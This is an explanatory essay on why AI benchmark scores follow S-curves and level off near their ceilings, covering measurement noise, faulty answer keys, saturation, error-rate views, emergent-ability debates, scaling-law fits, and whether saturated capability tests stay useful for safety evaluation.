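# Do AI benchmark scores level off as models improve, and what does a near-perfect score show?

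## Benchmarks, scores and what it means for them to level off

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Researchers give the same tasks to different models and compare the results. The tasks may be multiple-choice questions, photographs to label or software bugs to fix. Many current benchmarks test large language models, the programs behind chatbots. These models learn from huge amounts of text to predict what comes next.

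Scores on such tests have influenced AI research for decades. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) gives two cases. In 1987, a speech benchmark from DARPA, the US military's research agency, showed that the leading AI systems did no better than simple statistical methods, which helped cause a long decline in interest and funding. In 2012, a neural network easily beat its rivals at classifying images in the ImageNet benchmark, and the current wave of deep learning began. When scores on a well-known test stop rising, it is often because the models have already earned nearly all the available points. Given this history, though, many people take a plateau as evidence about the progress of AI itself, and sometimes they are right.

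### What goes into a score

The simplest score is the share of tasks that a model gets right, so 180 correct answers out of 200 make 90 percent. Because the number of tasks is limited, the score has some random error. The typical size of this error, called the standard error, is √(s(1 − s)/n) for a share s on n tasks. Here it is 2.1 points, so a model that scores 93 percent may be no better. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of 445 benchmarks, found that researchers rarely run statistical tests on their results. Scores also depend on how the questions are asked. The research institute Epoch AI ran a version of the model Claude 3.5 Sonnet 16 times on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and got an average of 55 percent, give or take 3 points. The developer had reported 65 percent, and Epoch AI attributes the gap to differences in test settings.

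On many benchmarks, random guessing earns a score above zero, called the chance floor. The floor is 25 percent on MMLU, a collection of four-option questions on subjects from genetics to international law. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, reports that OpenAI's GPT-2 scored 32.4 percent on MMLU, not far above guessing, GPT-3 scored 43.9 percent, GPT-4 scored 86.4 percent, and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2 percent in 2025.

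A benchmark's attainable ceiling, the highest score a faultless solver could get with the existing answer key, is not always 100 percent. Around 6.5 percent of MMLU's questions contain errors, and Lee puts its ceiling at about 93 percent. *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024) documented such errors by checking a subset of the questions by hand. Some faults are elementary. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues, 2025) cites an arithmetic question that mentions 14 bags of cookies and then asks how many bags there are, for which the answer key gives 2. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, OpenAI's audit of the programming test SWE-Bench Pro, estimates that about 30 percent of the tasks are broken. If sound solutions fail on all of those, a perfect programmer would score about 70 percent.

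The human baseline is the measured score of a stated group of people on the same test, and it varies widely between tests. People score about 80 percent on a set of questions about images, according to *AI Benchmarks Hit Saturation* (2023), an interview from Stanford's institute for human-centered AI (HAI). On a virology test that the AI company Anthropic uses, experts average 22 percent. Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from April 2026, scored 57 percent.

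### What goes along the bottom of the graph

Researchers plot benchmark scores against several stand-ins for a model's quality, and the shape of the curve depends on which one they use. Anyone who says that scores level off therefore has to specify the stand-in.

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. Epoch AI's *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (2023) covered models whose training compute varied by a factor of 100,000. On an ordinary axis one metre wide, the smallest would sit a hundredth of a millimetre from the left edge, with many of the others crowded beside it. A logarithmic axis gives every tenfold increase the same width, but readers can easily miss diminishing returns on it. If a score rises by 10 points with each tenfold increase in compute, the graph is a straight line, even though each 10-point gain takes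 ten times as much compute as the one before.

Pretraining loss is a language model's average error in predicting the next piece of text, so lower is better. Two models trained with the same compute can have different losses if one developer struck a poor balance between the size of the model and the amount of text. To account for this, the 2023 study estimated each model's loss and converted it into "scaled compute", the compute that would reach that loss with the best possible balance.

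Release dates are easy to find, but a curve of scores against dates mixes the effects of larger budgets, better methods and company decisions about when to publish. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimates that developers need about six times less training compute each year to reach the same capability, so models trained with equal compute can differ in capability if they date from different times. The paper also proposes a measure of estimated ability, a single number for each model inferred from its results on many benchmarks. The units are arbitrary, and for its public index Epoch AI set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

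### Three claims that people run together

"AI is levelling off" can mean that scores level off, that capability levels off, or that either does so at about the human level. Only the claim about scores follows from arithmetic. If a model scores 80 on a test with a maximum of 100, all later models combined can add at most 20 points. Gains of 5 points a year could last at most four years. So if scores keep rising, the gains must eventually shrink toward zero. Explaining why scores usually follow an S-curve along the way takes a further argument.

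Scores on a test can level off while the models' capability keeps rising. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), lists a GPQA Diamond score of 94 percent for Anthropic's then newest models, and the company considers the test no longer useful at that level. Anthropic's Opus 4.8, Mythos Preview and Mythos 5 scored 34, 43 and 55 percent on RiemannBench, a test of research topics in mathematics. GPQA Diamond scores alone would not have shown that improvement. Anthropic found the same pattern within a set of AI-research tasks that it gave to Mythos Preview. It stopped reporting the tasks scored between 0 and 1 because they no longer separated recent models. Results kept improving on tasks with no upper limit on the score. In one, which asks the model to make training code run faster, the average speed-up rose from 17-fold to 34-fold to 52-fold over three models.

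A flat score is also compatible with flat capability. If models stopped improving just as they reached the top of a test, their scores would look the same as if they had kept improving. A score can also rise without a matching gain in capability when the training data includes test questions. Researchers call this contamination. In *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), OpenAI gave it as a reason for abandoning SWE-bench Verified, a standard programming test.

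Capability is hard to put a number on, which makes it hard to tell when it levels off. Lizka (2026), in *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem*, argues that most scores can loosely rank models but cannot show how far apart they are. If a benchmark's designers choose many tasks that are about equally hard, scores will jump when models reach that difficulty, and the jump reflects the choice of tasks as much as any leap in the models. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* (2026) goes further, arguing that none of the usual measures, including loss and estimated ability, has units that stand for equal amounts of capability. A pupil who scores 6 out of 10, for example, is not 50 percent better at mathematics than one who scores 4. If that is right, there is no clear way to tell whether progress in capability is slowing. It is easier to tell whether progress has stopped,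 since a single newer model doing something older ones could not is enough to show that it hasn't.

A score must start to level off before it reaches the top of its test, but the human baseline may be far below the top. On the virology test, a model outscored the experts with more than 40 points still left on the scale. On the questions about images, the best model in Stanford HAI's account scored 84.3 percent, compared with 80 for humans. On some other tests people score close to the maximum, which is unsurprising because people write the questions and supply the answers. Model scores on those tests will level off near the human level even if nothing about human ability limits the models.

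### Points and errors

Suppose a model scores 90 percent on a test with an answer key that has no errors, its successor scores 99 percent, and the next one scores 99.9 percent. The gain shrinks from 9 points to 0.9, but each successor makes a tenth as many mistakes as the model before it, so progress measured by errors has not slowed.

| Score | Gain in points | Failures per 1,000 tasks | Steps in a row before the chance of a clean run drops to half |
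|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | | 100 | about 7 |
| 99% | 9 | 10 | about 69 |
| 99.9% | 0.9 | 1 | about 693 |

The last column treats the score as the chance of getting one step of a longer job right, and applies a formula from *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025). If a model gets each step right with probability p, and one mistake spoils the job, its chance of finishing t steps is p to the power t. Setting that chance to one half gives t = ln(0.5)/ln(p), the length of job the model finishes half the time. The formula assumes that mistakes are independent and equally likely at every step, and that the model never corrects one. In the paper's experiments, however, accuracy per step fell as the job went on, partly because models that saw their own earlier mistakes made more of them. The experiments still showed that models with nearly equal accuracy on one step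 can differ widely on longer jobs. When the task was to look up numbers and keep a running sum, all but the smallest models got the first step right nearly every time, but the larger ones kept going for many more steps.

Whether to count points or errors depends on how much harm a failure does. Points are the right measure when tasks are independent and someone can easily handle the failures. At a help desk with 1,000 requests a day, a model that improves from 90 to 99 percent leaves staff 90 fewer requests to handle, and a further improvement to 99.9 percent removes only 9 more. The error rate is the right measure when failures do damage or when one mistake ruins a long piece of work. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* gives the control inputs of an autopilot as a possible example, where anything short of the last fraction of a percent may be useless. It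 also gives scientific discovery as an opposite example, where any success at all could be transformative and a higher success rate would be a bonus.

Error rates can mislead when a benchmark contains faulty questions. If such questions limit the best achievable score on MMLU to 93 percent, a rise from 90 to 91.5 percent halves the shortfall, from 3 points to 1.5, even though the measured error rate falls only from 10 percent to 8.5. Vendrow and colleagues checked samples of fifteen older benchmarks and removed or corrected the faulty questions. They found that for most of these benchmarks, faulty questions caused more than half of the models' apparent failures. They then reported the number of errors instead of the percentage correct, because differences among models scoring in the high nineties are hard to see in percentages.

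### Saturation

Researchers call a benchmark saturated when the best models have little room left to improve on it. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) defines saturation by two conditions: the top models' scores are too close together to separate statistically, and they are close to the ceiling. MMLU meets both, with the leading models since 2024 all scoring between 88 and 93 percent. If the top models cluster at 40 percent, the paper calls this stagnation. The cause may then be the models or a noisy test, and a new kind of model may spread the scores out again. In practice, saturation and stagnation are hard to tell apart because few benchmarks come with a reliable estimate of their ceiling. Reaching the human baseline does not count as saturation under this definition, since models above it may still differ measurably.

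A benchmark gets worse at telling models apart even before their scores reach the maximum. A 2026 post, *A benchmark is a sensor*, shows this with a simple model of Tier 4 of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. A score of 50 percent gives an estimate of an AI model's ability to within 0.75 units on Epoch AI's index, but a score of 95 percent gives one only to within 4 units. The post assumes the same amount of noise at every score, which probably overstates the difference, because scores near the top tend to vary less.

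Models can saturate a benchmark without mastering the task. Akhtar and colleagues accept that a valid benchmark can count as solved once it is saturated. But Vendrow and colleagues found real failures on most of their cleaned tests, where no leading model of January 2025 answered every question correctly. One question described someone stirring coffee with a pen until "it" gets full of ink, and asked whether "it" was the pen or the coffee. Most of the models failed to pick the coffee.

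### Who relies on the curves

Forecasters extend past scores to predict what later models will do. A forecaster who mistakes the leveling off near a test's maximum score for a slowdown in AI progress will expect new capabilities to arrive later than they do. Extending the steep middle of the curve in a straight line is also a mistake, because it soon leads to predicted scores above 100 percent.

Developers use scores to choose between versions of a model and to decide what to work on next. If they look only at points, they may discard a change that halves the errors because it adds just one point. They may also spend effort on matching a faulty answer key if they ignore the ceiling. Vendrow and colleagues argue that because the field tends to retire a benchmark at 90 to 95 percent, developers have little reason to remove the remaining errors, even though those errors may matter to a hospital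 or an insurer. Higher scores do not automatically solve this problem. Researchers in a Princeton project on AI agents report that the reliability of reasoning models improves more slowly than their accuracy.

Misreading scores that have levelled off can be dangerous in safety evaluation. Evaluators often use a test to show that a model cannot do something, which works only as long as models fail it. Anthropic used its AI-research tasks this way, because a model that failed them lacked skills it would probably need to speed up AI development dramatically. Mythos Preview, like the models just before it, passed the thresholds on nearly all of the tasks, and Anthropic concluded that they no longer gave any evidence that a model's capability was below the danger level. An evaluator who assumed that capability had stopped rising because the scores had would be reassured by a test that could no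 longer detect dangerous capability. But full marks would not prove that the model had reached the danger level either. Anthropic judged that it had not, mainly because in daily use the model did not come close to replacing the company's researchers, and conceded that outsiders would find the basis for that judgement hard to inspect.

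## Why scores between 0 and 100 percent follow an S-curve

Benchmark scores often rise slowly at first, then steeply, and then flatten. The 100 percent limit alone does not explain this shape. Even if the model's own progress does not slow down, the shape arises because tasks vary in difficulty and because many tasks consist of steps that must all succeed.

### The spread of difficulty

Suppose every task has a difficulty, and a model solves the tasks whose difficulty is below its ability and fails the rest. Its score is then the share of tasks with difficulty below its ability. Plotted against ability, this share is the cumulative distribution of task difficulty. If a model's ability grows steadily, its score follows that curve over time.

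For example, suppose a task's difficulty is the time a person needs to do it, and the typical task takes an hour. Task lengths follow a bell curve (a normal distribution) on a scale of doublings, with a standard deviation of two doublings, so about two thirds of the tasks take between 15 minutes and 4 hours. The model's ability is the longest task it can do, and it doubles three times a year, an eightfold increase.

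| Year | Longest task the model can do | Position relative to the typical task | Score | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.5 minutes | 1.5 standard deviations below | 7% | |
| 2 | 1 hour | equal | 50% | 43 |
| 3 | 8 hours | 1.5 standard deviations above | 93% | 43 |
| 4 | 64 hours | 3 standard deviations above | 99.9% | 7 |

The model improves by the same factor every year, but its score gains only 7 points in the last year because only 7 percent of the tasks take longer than 8 hours. In a fifth year, the score could gain at most a tenth of a point.

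The S-shape comes from the hump in the bell curve, so a test with a different mix of tasks gives a different graph. If the designers spread the tasks evenly over the scale of doublings, scores rise in a straight line and stop abruptly at 100 percent. Suppose instead that half of the tasks take about a minute and the other half about 17 hours, each group with a standard deviation of one doubling. A model that improves at the same rate as before will spend two years between 49 and 51 percent, while the longest task it can do grows from 4 minutes to more than 4 hours. A year later it will score 92 percent. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical treatment of deep learning, warns that pooling easy and hard tasks can create this kind of apparent threshold, and recommends examining results separately for each difficulty level.

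Real models have no sharp cutoff. They fail some easy tasks and solve some hard ones, which stretches the curve. If the cutoff varies from task to task with a standard deviation of 1.5 doublings, the two spreads combine to √(2² + 1.5²) = 2.5 doublings, and the yearly scores become 12, 50, 88 and 99 percent. Difficulty also has more than one dimension. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) rate tasks on 18 scales, such as logical reasoning and knowledge of particular fields. A model that is strong on most of these scales can still fail a task that exceeds its ability on one.

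The shape of the curve alone cannot show whether AI progress is slowing. If task difficulty is spread symmetrically and models improve steadily, the upper half of the curve mirrors the lower half. A slowdown stretches the upper half, but so does a long tail of very hard tasks. To tell the two apart, an analyst needs a separate measure of task difficulty or model ability, for example from a joint fit across many benchmarks.

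### Floors and ceilings

Researchers often replace the bell curve's cumulative distribution with the logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which has nearly the same shape and simpler algebra. With room for guessing and for faulty answer keys, the formula becomes:

score = c + (A − c) × σ(k(x − m))

Here x is the analyst's measure of model quality, such as the logarithm of training compute. The floor c is the score from guessing. The asymptote A is the level the curve approaches but never passes, which should equal the attainable ceiling if models keep improving. The midpoint m is the value of x at which the score is halfway between c and A. With MMLU's floor of 25 percent and a ceiling of 93, halfway is 59 percent. The constant k sets the steepness. At the midpoint, the score rises at a rate of k(A − c)/4 per unit of x, so a test with a high floor or a low ceiling has a shallower curve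 even when models improve just as fast. Offering fewer answer options raises the floor. Zhou and colleagues point out that this makes a question easier to get right without changing the thinking it requires.

The formula becomes a straight line when the analyst plots the log-odds, ln((score − c)/(A − score)), which equals k(x − m). A bend in that line would be a sign of a real slowdown, provided the ceiling is right. Suppose the true ceiling is 93 percent, the floor is zero, and three successive models score 83.7, 92.1 and 92.9 percent. With the correct ceiling, the log-odds rise by 2.4 and then by 2.2, so progress is almost steady. An analyst who assumes a ceiling of 100 percent gets rises of 0.8 and 0.1, and will wrongly conclude that the models have nearly stopped improving.

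### Why early scores do not reveal the ceiling

It might seem that a forecaster could fit this formula to early scores and read off A. The algebra rules this out. Far below the midpoint, σ(z) is almost equal to e^z, so the formula reduces to an exponential:

score ≈ c + [(A − c)e^(−km)] × e^(kx)

The asymptote and the midpoint appear only inside the square brackets. A forecaster can determine k and the bracket's value from early data, but not the bracket's two factors separately. If the forecaster doubles A − c and moves the midpoint later by ln(2)/k, the bracket keeps the same value and the early part of the curve barely changes.

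The table compares two such curves, both with a floor of zero and a steepness of 1 per year. One levels off at 50 percent, with its midpoint at year 5, and the other levels off at 100 percent, with its midpoint at about year 5.7.

| Year | Score if the asymptote is 50% | Score if the asymptote is 100% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| 3 | 6.0 | 6.3 |
| 4 | 13.4 | 15.5 |
| 5 | 25.0 | 33.3 |
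| 6 | 36.6 | 57.6 |
| 8 | 47.6 | 90.9 |

On a test with 200 tasks, a score near 15 percent has a standard error of about 2.5 points, which is more than the gap between the curves in year 4. The test would need about 16,000 tasks for the gap in year 3 to reach two standard errors. By the time the curves separate clearly, the lower one has reached its midpoint. An asymptote fitted to earlier scores mostly reflects noise or the forecaster's initial assumptions. It is better to set the asymptote, A, from outside information, such as how many answers in the key are wrong.

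A flat stretch can mislead in the same way. *Bayesian Neural Scaling Law Extrapolation with Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (2025) points out that a curve that has been flat so far may have reached its limit or may not have started improving yet.

### A rival to the S-curve

The logistic formula also assumes that the way a score takes off tells us how it will level off, since the single constant k governs both. Caballero, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws*, propose a more flexible formula without that assumption. It starts from a power law, in which each tenfold increase in x divides the remaining error by the same factor. A power law is a straight line when both axes are logarithmic. The formula joins several such lines with smooth bends, which the paper calls breaks:

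y = a + b·x^(−c₀) × ∏ᵢ (1 + (x/dᵢ)^(1/fᵢ))^(−cᵢfᵢ)

Here y is usually an error rate or a loss, and x is the compute, data or model size. The constant a is the error that remains however large x becomes, b sets the overall height, and c₀ is the slope of the first segment. Each break i has a position dᵢ, a change of slope cᵢ and a width fᵢ, which is smaller for sharper bends.

If a model starts out guessing, c₀ is zero. With one break, the formula is then y = a + b(1 + (x/d)^(1/f))^(−cf), which is a logistic curve in the logarithm of x if cf equals 1. But c can take other values. At the start of the curve, only 1/f and the combination cf/d^(1/f) affect the error, so very different values of c can fit the same early data. After the break, the remaining error shrinks in proportion to x^(−c). Cutting that error tenfold takes ten times as much compute or data if c is 1, but about 2,000 times as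 much if c is 0.3.

Caballero and colleagues compared formulas by fitting them to smaller training runs and predicting larger ones, with the amount of training data as x. Theirs gave the most accurate predictions on 69 percent of 72 image-classification cases and 75 percent of 20 language cases. One of the four other formulas, which includes the logistic curve as a special case, was the most accurate on 14 percent of the image cases and none of the language cases. Flexibility helps their formula in such a comparison, but with enough breaks it can fit any smooth curve, as they acknowledge. Even with a single break it has up to six constants, and a handful of noisy scores from published models may not be enough to estimate them.

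The researchers also tested how far ahead they could predict with the paper's formula. They trained small models to add four-digit numbers, repeating the training more than a thousand times for each amount of data to average out chance. Performance began to improve sharply at around 415 training examples, but they could predict the rest of the curve only if the fit included runs with at least 720 examples. In a simulation without noise, they still needed data up to about 415. They conclude that scores from before a sharp break are often useless for predicting what comes after it, and that no current method can predict a sharp break far beyond the largest model in the data. This is a reason to doubt confident forecasts of either a plateau or continued growth.

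### Tasks made of many steps

An S-curve can also arise when all the tasks are equally hard. If one mistake spoils a job, a model with accuracy p per step finishes a job of k steps with probability p^k. Raising accuracy from 99 to 99.9 percent per step therefore raises the chance of finishing 100 steps from 37 to 90 percent.

If the error rate per step halves with every new model, starting from 8 percent, scores on a 100-step task will be roughly 0, 2, 13, 37, 61, 78 and 88 percent. The rise is steepest near 37 percent, where the model makes one mistake per task on average, and scores approach 100 percent more slowly than they climb away from 0. Longer tasks give almost the same curve at a later date, so a test with 200 steps per task runs one model generation behind a test with 100.

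Test designers sometimes make a benchmark harder through this effect, knowingly or not. Zhou and colleagues call this amalgamation. If an exercise contains ten simple additions and earns credit only when all ten are right, a pupil who gets each sum right 95 percent of the time will pass only about 60 percent of the exercises. The exercise requires no more arithmetic skill than a single sum, so a reader who treats the score as a measure of that skill will underestimate the pupil.

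Sinha and colleagues used the same algebra to argue that the length of task a model can complete can grow exponentially even as gains on short tasks shrink. Each doubling of that length requires a smaller increase in accuracy per step, from 50 percent to 71, 84, 92, 96 and then 98 percent. Task length has no maximum, although forecasters disagree about whether its growth will eventually follow an S-curve too.

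Their running-sum experiments show how far real models depart from the formula. The researchers gave each model a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. At each turn they named a word, and the model had to look up its number and add it to a running total. The task tests only careful execution, because it needs no planning or outside knowledge. Even the best model in this experiment, a version of Qwen3 with 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), made a mistake within 15 steps in more than half of its runs. A model with a constant 99 percent accuracy per step would take 69 steps to fail that often.

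To find out why, the researchers rewrote the record of earlier turns. The more wrong totals they inserted, the more mistakes the models made on later turns. When they corrected every earlier total, the largest models stayed nearly perfect at turn 100, so the length of the record was not their main problem. Larger models were as vulnerable to their own past mistakes as smaller ones. But Qwen3 models that write out their reasoning before answering were unaffected, even when every earlier answer in the record was wrong.

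Finally, the researchers measured the most additions each model could do in a single turn with at least 80 percent accuracy. GPT-5 managed 2,176, and Claude 4 Sonnet came second with 432. If errors were independent, those lengths would correspond to 99.99 and 99.95 percent accuracy per step, a difference that few ordinary benchmarks could detect. The researchers acknowledge that the task is artificial and that doing well on it is necessary but not sufficient for long real-world work.

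When errors are not independent, p^k can also underestimate how often a model finishes a task. A model that gets every step wrong in one run out of ten and every step right in the other nine has a per-step accuracy of 90 percent. The formula gives it almost no chance of finishing 100 steps, but it finishes 90 percent of the time. A model that corrects its own mistakes will also finish more often than the formula predicts.

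The result also depends on what counts as a step. Language models write in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and some critics have applied p^k to every token in an answer. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) cites a measurement in which only about 9 percent of the tokens in ordinary text were critical. Models' success on tasks closely tracked how well they predicted those tokens and had little to do with how well they predicted the rest. With an error rate of 0.1 percent per token, a model gets 1,000 tokens in a row right 37 percent of the time, but it gets the 90 critical ones among them right 91 percent of the time. The true figure for critical tokens may be lower, since they are probably harder to predict.

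### How scores can climb while loss flattens

Pretraining loss usually falls as a power law in compute, toward a floor. Each tenfold increase in compute therefore reduces loss by less than the one before, which people often cite as evidence of diminishing returns. Test scores, however, can rise by more with each tenfold increase for a long time. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) gives a formula that explains why. A model's chance of producing the right token is e^(−loss), where the loss is its error on that token. If an answer consists of L tokens that must all be right, and errors are independent, the chance of a correct answer is e^(−L × loss).

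In the following example, the answer has ten tokens, and the loss on them halves with every tenfold increase in compute.

| Compute | Loss per token | Reduction in loss | Score | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.64 | | 0.2% | |
| 10 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 4% | 4 |
| 100 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 20% | 16 |
| 1,000 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 45% | 25 |
| 10,000 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 67% | 22 |
| 100,000 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 82% | 15 |

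The reduction in loss gets smaller in every row, while the gain in score grows until the fourth row and then shrinks. The same steady halving therefore looks like diminishing returns from the start when measured by loss, but like acceleration and then a slowdown when measured by score.

In practice, the loss that developers report is an average over all kinds of text, much of it unrelated to a given test. If one token in a hundred involves mathematics, halving the loss on those tokens from 1 to 0.5 lowers the average by only 0.005. The average is still a good guide to scores under controlled conditions. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, trained more than 30 models with between 300 million and 32 billion parameters and gave them 12 tests. Models with the same loss got about the same scores, whatever their size.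 All of these models used the same mixture of text and basic design, so the result does not show that losses from different developers are comparable.

### The dispute over sudden abilities

Researchers have argued about the steep part of the curve as much as the flat part. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. They argued that nobody could predict such abilities by extrapolating from the results of smaller models. If so, a new model might acquire a dangerous skill without warning.

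Schaeffer and colleagues replied that most of the reported jumps came from the scoring rule. More than 92 percent of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under one of two rules that give no partial credit. One requires the output to match the answer exactly, and the other requires the model to rate the correct option above all the others. They then tested four models from the GPT-3 family on multiplying two-digit numbers and adding four-digit numbers. Scores for exact answers jumped with model size, but the number of wrong tokens in the same outputs fell smoothly. With a larger set of questions, they found that the small models, which had seemed unable to do the arithmetic, got some answers exactly right. They also produced "emergent" abilities in image-processing networks by choosing a strict enough scoring rule.

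The paper states that its assumption of independent errors is false but justifies it as an approximation that reproduces the published curves. Partial credit can also be misleading. An answer of 9,346 instead of 2,346 has only one wrong digit but is off by 7,000, so smooth improvement in per-digit accuracy may be of little use to someone who needs the correct sum.

Later experiments found jumps that remain when the scoring rule changes. On MMLU and three other tests of exam questions and word problems, Du and colleagues found that their models did no better than chance until loss fell to about 2.2, and then began to improve. For the two multiple-choice tests, they also measured the probability that a model gave to the correct option, which changes continuously, and found the same threshold. The Brier score, another continuous measure, improved a little before the threshold, but they argue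 that this does not necessarily reflect better knowledge of the answers.

*Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes an information lookup task that a language model can solve only if it has a minimum number of layers, so the threshold is a property of the model.

Chance also affects the shape of the curve. Developers usually train one model of each size, but Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained hundreds of small models that differed only in their random starting point. They taught the models to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, some models mostly succeeded and the rest mostly failed. The share of successful models grew gradually with size, but anyone who trained one model per size could see a sudden jump or a smooth rise by chance. In another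 experiment, the researchers partly erased a small language model in 80 different random ways and retrained each version on a mixture that included MMLU questions. Some versions relearned how to answer multiple-choice questions and others scored near zero. The split remained when the researchers used a continuous measure of loss.

*Understanding AI from the Inside*, a review from November 2026, concludes that the scoring rule explains some but not all of the reported jumps. A smoother measure may therefore warn forecasters of some jumps in dangerous abilities, but they cannot count on it for every ability.

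### A proof that reliability has a ceiling

*Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (Majumdar, 2026) proves that every task has a ceiling on reliability that no model can exceed, however large. Reliability as the theorem defines it is not the same quantity as a test score, so the theorem does not establish that scores level off.

Let X be the prompt and Y the reference answer. The entropy H(Y) measures how uncertain the answer is before anyone reads the prompt, and the mutual information I(X;Y) measures how much of that uncertainty the prompt removes. The ceiling is the ratio R* = I(X;Y)/H(Y). The theorem shows that the information the model's output carries about the reference answer, divided by H(Y), cannot exceed R*. The proof assumes that the model has access to the reference answer only through the prompt, and it uses the standard result that processing a signal cannot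 add information about its source.

This ratio differs from the percentage of correct answers. If the reference answer to each question is the result of a coin toss that the prompt does not reveal, R* is zero, but a model that guesses will score 50 percent. If the prompt fully determines the answer, as in arithmetic or formal proofs, R* is 1 and the theorem sets no limit below perfection. The same is true of code if the specification is complete and any program that works counts as correct. R* falls between 0 and 1 when the prompt leaves out something relevant, such as the result of a medical test, and a user can raise the ceiling by supplying it. Majumdar finds a permanent gap only where correctness depends on taste or judgement, as in creative writing.

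The theorem therefore gives little reason to expect scores to plateau below 100 percent on mathematics or programming tests with correct answer keys. A faulty key can cause such a plateau, since nobody can deduce an arbitrary mistake from the question. The theorem also does not tie the ceiling to human ability, because the same limit applies to a person who has only the prompt.

The paper also includes a result about long outputs that closely resembles the p^k argument. If a model has at least a probability ε of a fatal error at every step, its chance of an acceptable output of L steps is at most e^(−εL). For 100 steps, this limit is 37 percent when ε is 1 percent and 90 percent when ε is 0.1 percent. The result assumes that later steps never undo an error and that ε has a fixed minimum. It does not rule out that better models can keep lowering ε. The paper further proves that a checker that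 catches and corrects errors along the way slows the decline as outputs get longer.

The paper also derives a scaling law for loss, in which the scarcer of model size and training data limits progress. The loss follows a power law largely because Majumdar assumes that the strength of the statistical patterns in the training tasks and the resources needed to represent each pattern also follow power laws. As evidence for the ceilings, the paper shows that mathematics benchmarks with exact checking tend to level off near perfect scores, while most writing benchmarks level off well below the maximum. This fits the theory, but R* can't be observed directly, and writing scores would also stall below the maximum if the judges rarely gave full marks.

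## Curves fitted to published models and how well they predicted

Theory alone is not enough to predict where a real score curve will bend or how high it will go. Researchers can estimate both, without the expense of training models themselves, by fitting a curve to the scores of models that others have already released. When newer models appear, anyone can compare their scores with the curve's predictions.

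### Extrapolating from GPT-3

*Extrapolating GPT-N performance* (Finnveden, 2023) collects three posts that applied this method to OpenAI's GPT-3. The first, from 2020, used OpenAI's published scores for eight models, from small versions up to the full GPT-3. The tests fell into 11 categories, including translation, reading comprehension and arithmetic.

Scores on such different tests are hard to compare, because a guesser gets 50 percent on yes-or-no questions and almost nothing on sums. Finnveden therefore rescaled them:

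normalised score = (score − chance floor) / (maximum − chance floor)

On this scale, 0 means random guessing and 1 means the best possible result. The post's maximum was a guess, set about 5 percent above the human score where one was available. The guess matters most for high scores. On a four-option test, a raw score of 90 percent becomes 93 percent if the maximum is 95 but 87 percent if it is 100, which nearly doubles the remaining gap to the maximum.

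The horizontal axis showed pretraining loss. OpenAI had trained all eight models on 300 billion tokens, far more than the small ones needed for their size, so a plot against size would have understated the benefit of scale. Finnveden fitted straight lines and logistic curves, then used OpenAI's formulas for loss to estimate how much compute further progress would take. Scores in most categories had risen at similar and fairly steady rates, but those on arithmetic, unscrambling words, and ANLI, a set of questions that people wrote to fool earlier models, stayed near the floor until the largest models. Finnveden forecast that scores would not come close to the maximum without at least 1,000 times as much compute, and probably would with 100,000 to 1,000,000 times as much.

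*PaLM in "Extrapolating GPT-N performance"* (Finnveden, 2022) made the first check by adding scores from PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, to the graph without refitting the curves. PaLM scored above the curve on SuperGLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests, and close to it on common sense and reading. It scored below the curve on general-knowledge questions, completing passages and working out what a pronoun refers to. Its average across categories matched the trend, but Finnveden gave this little weight, partly because the average counted every category equally for no particular reason. Two years of better training methods should also have put PaLM above a trend fitted to GPT-3, so only matching it could count as slightly disappointing.

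GPT-4 and PaLM-2 followed in 2023. OpenAI reported GPT-4's results on only four of the benchmarks. GPT-4 scored above the curve on grade-school science questions, matched it on one common-sense test, and fell below it on a second common-sense test and on a reading test involving arithmetic. The average again matched the curve.

The curves therefore predicted scores reasonably well, but the check was loose. Neither company had published the losses needed for the graph, so Finnveden had to infer them from estimates of model size, training data or compute. For PaLM-2, plausible values for compute ranged from 3.9 × 10²⁴ to 1.4 × 10²⁵ operations. If scores rise by 10 points with each tenfold increase in compute, that uncertainty alone could hide an error of more than 5 points. Models had also nearly solved several of the tests by then, which left little room for a forecast to be wrong.

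### Hiding the larger models

Epoch AI's 2023 study, by David Owen, used more data, covering 11 model architectures in 36 sizes. Its benchmarks were MMLU and BIG-Bench, a large and varied collection of tasks. Owen fitted a logistic curve to predict each model's score from its estimated loss. To test the method, he fitted the curve to all but the models with the lowest losses, then compared its predictions for those models with their actual scores.

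When the hidden models used up to ten times as much compute as the visible ones, the average error for a whole benchmark was 6 percentage points, and it grew as the predictions reached further ahead. An error of that size is tolerable in the steep part of the curve, where scores can climb by tens of points, but it is too large to be of much use near the top, since the leading models' scores on MMLU differ by less than 6 points. The method also did badly when all the visible models had low scores, as one would expect if early scores are weak evidence about the rest of the curve.

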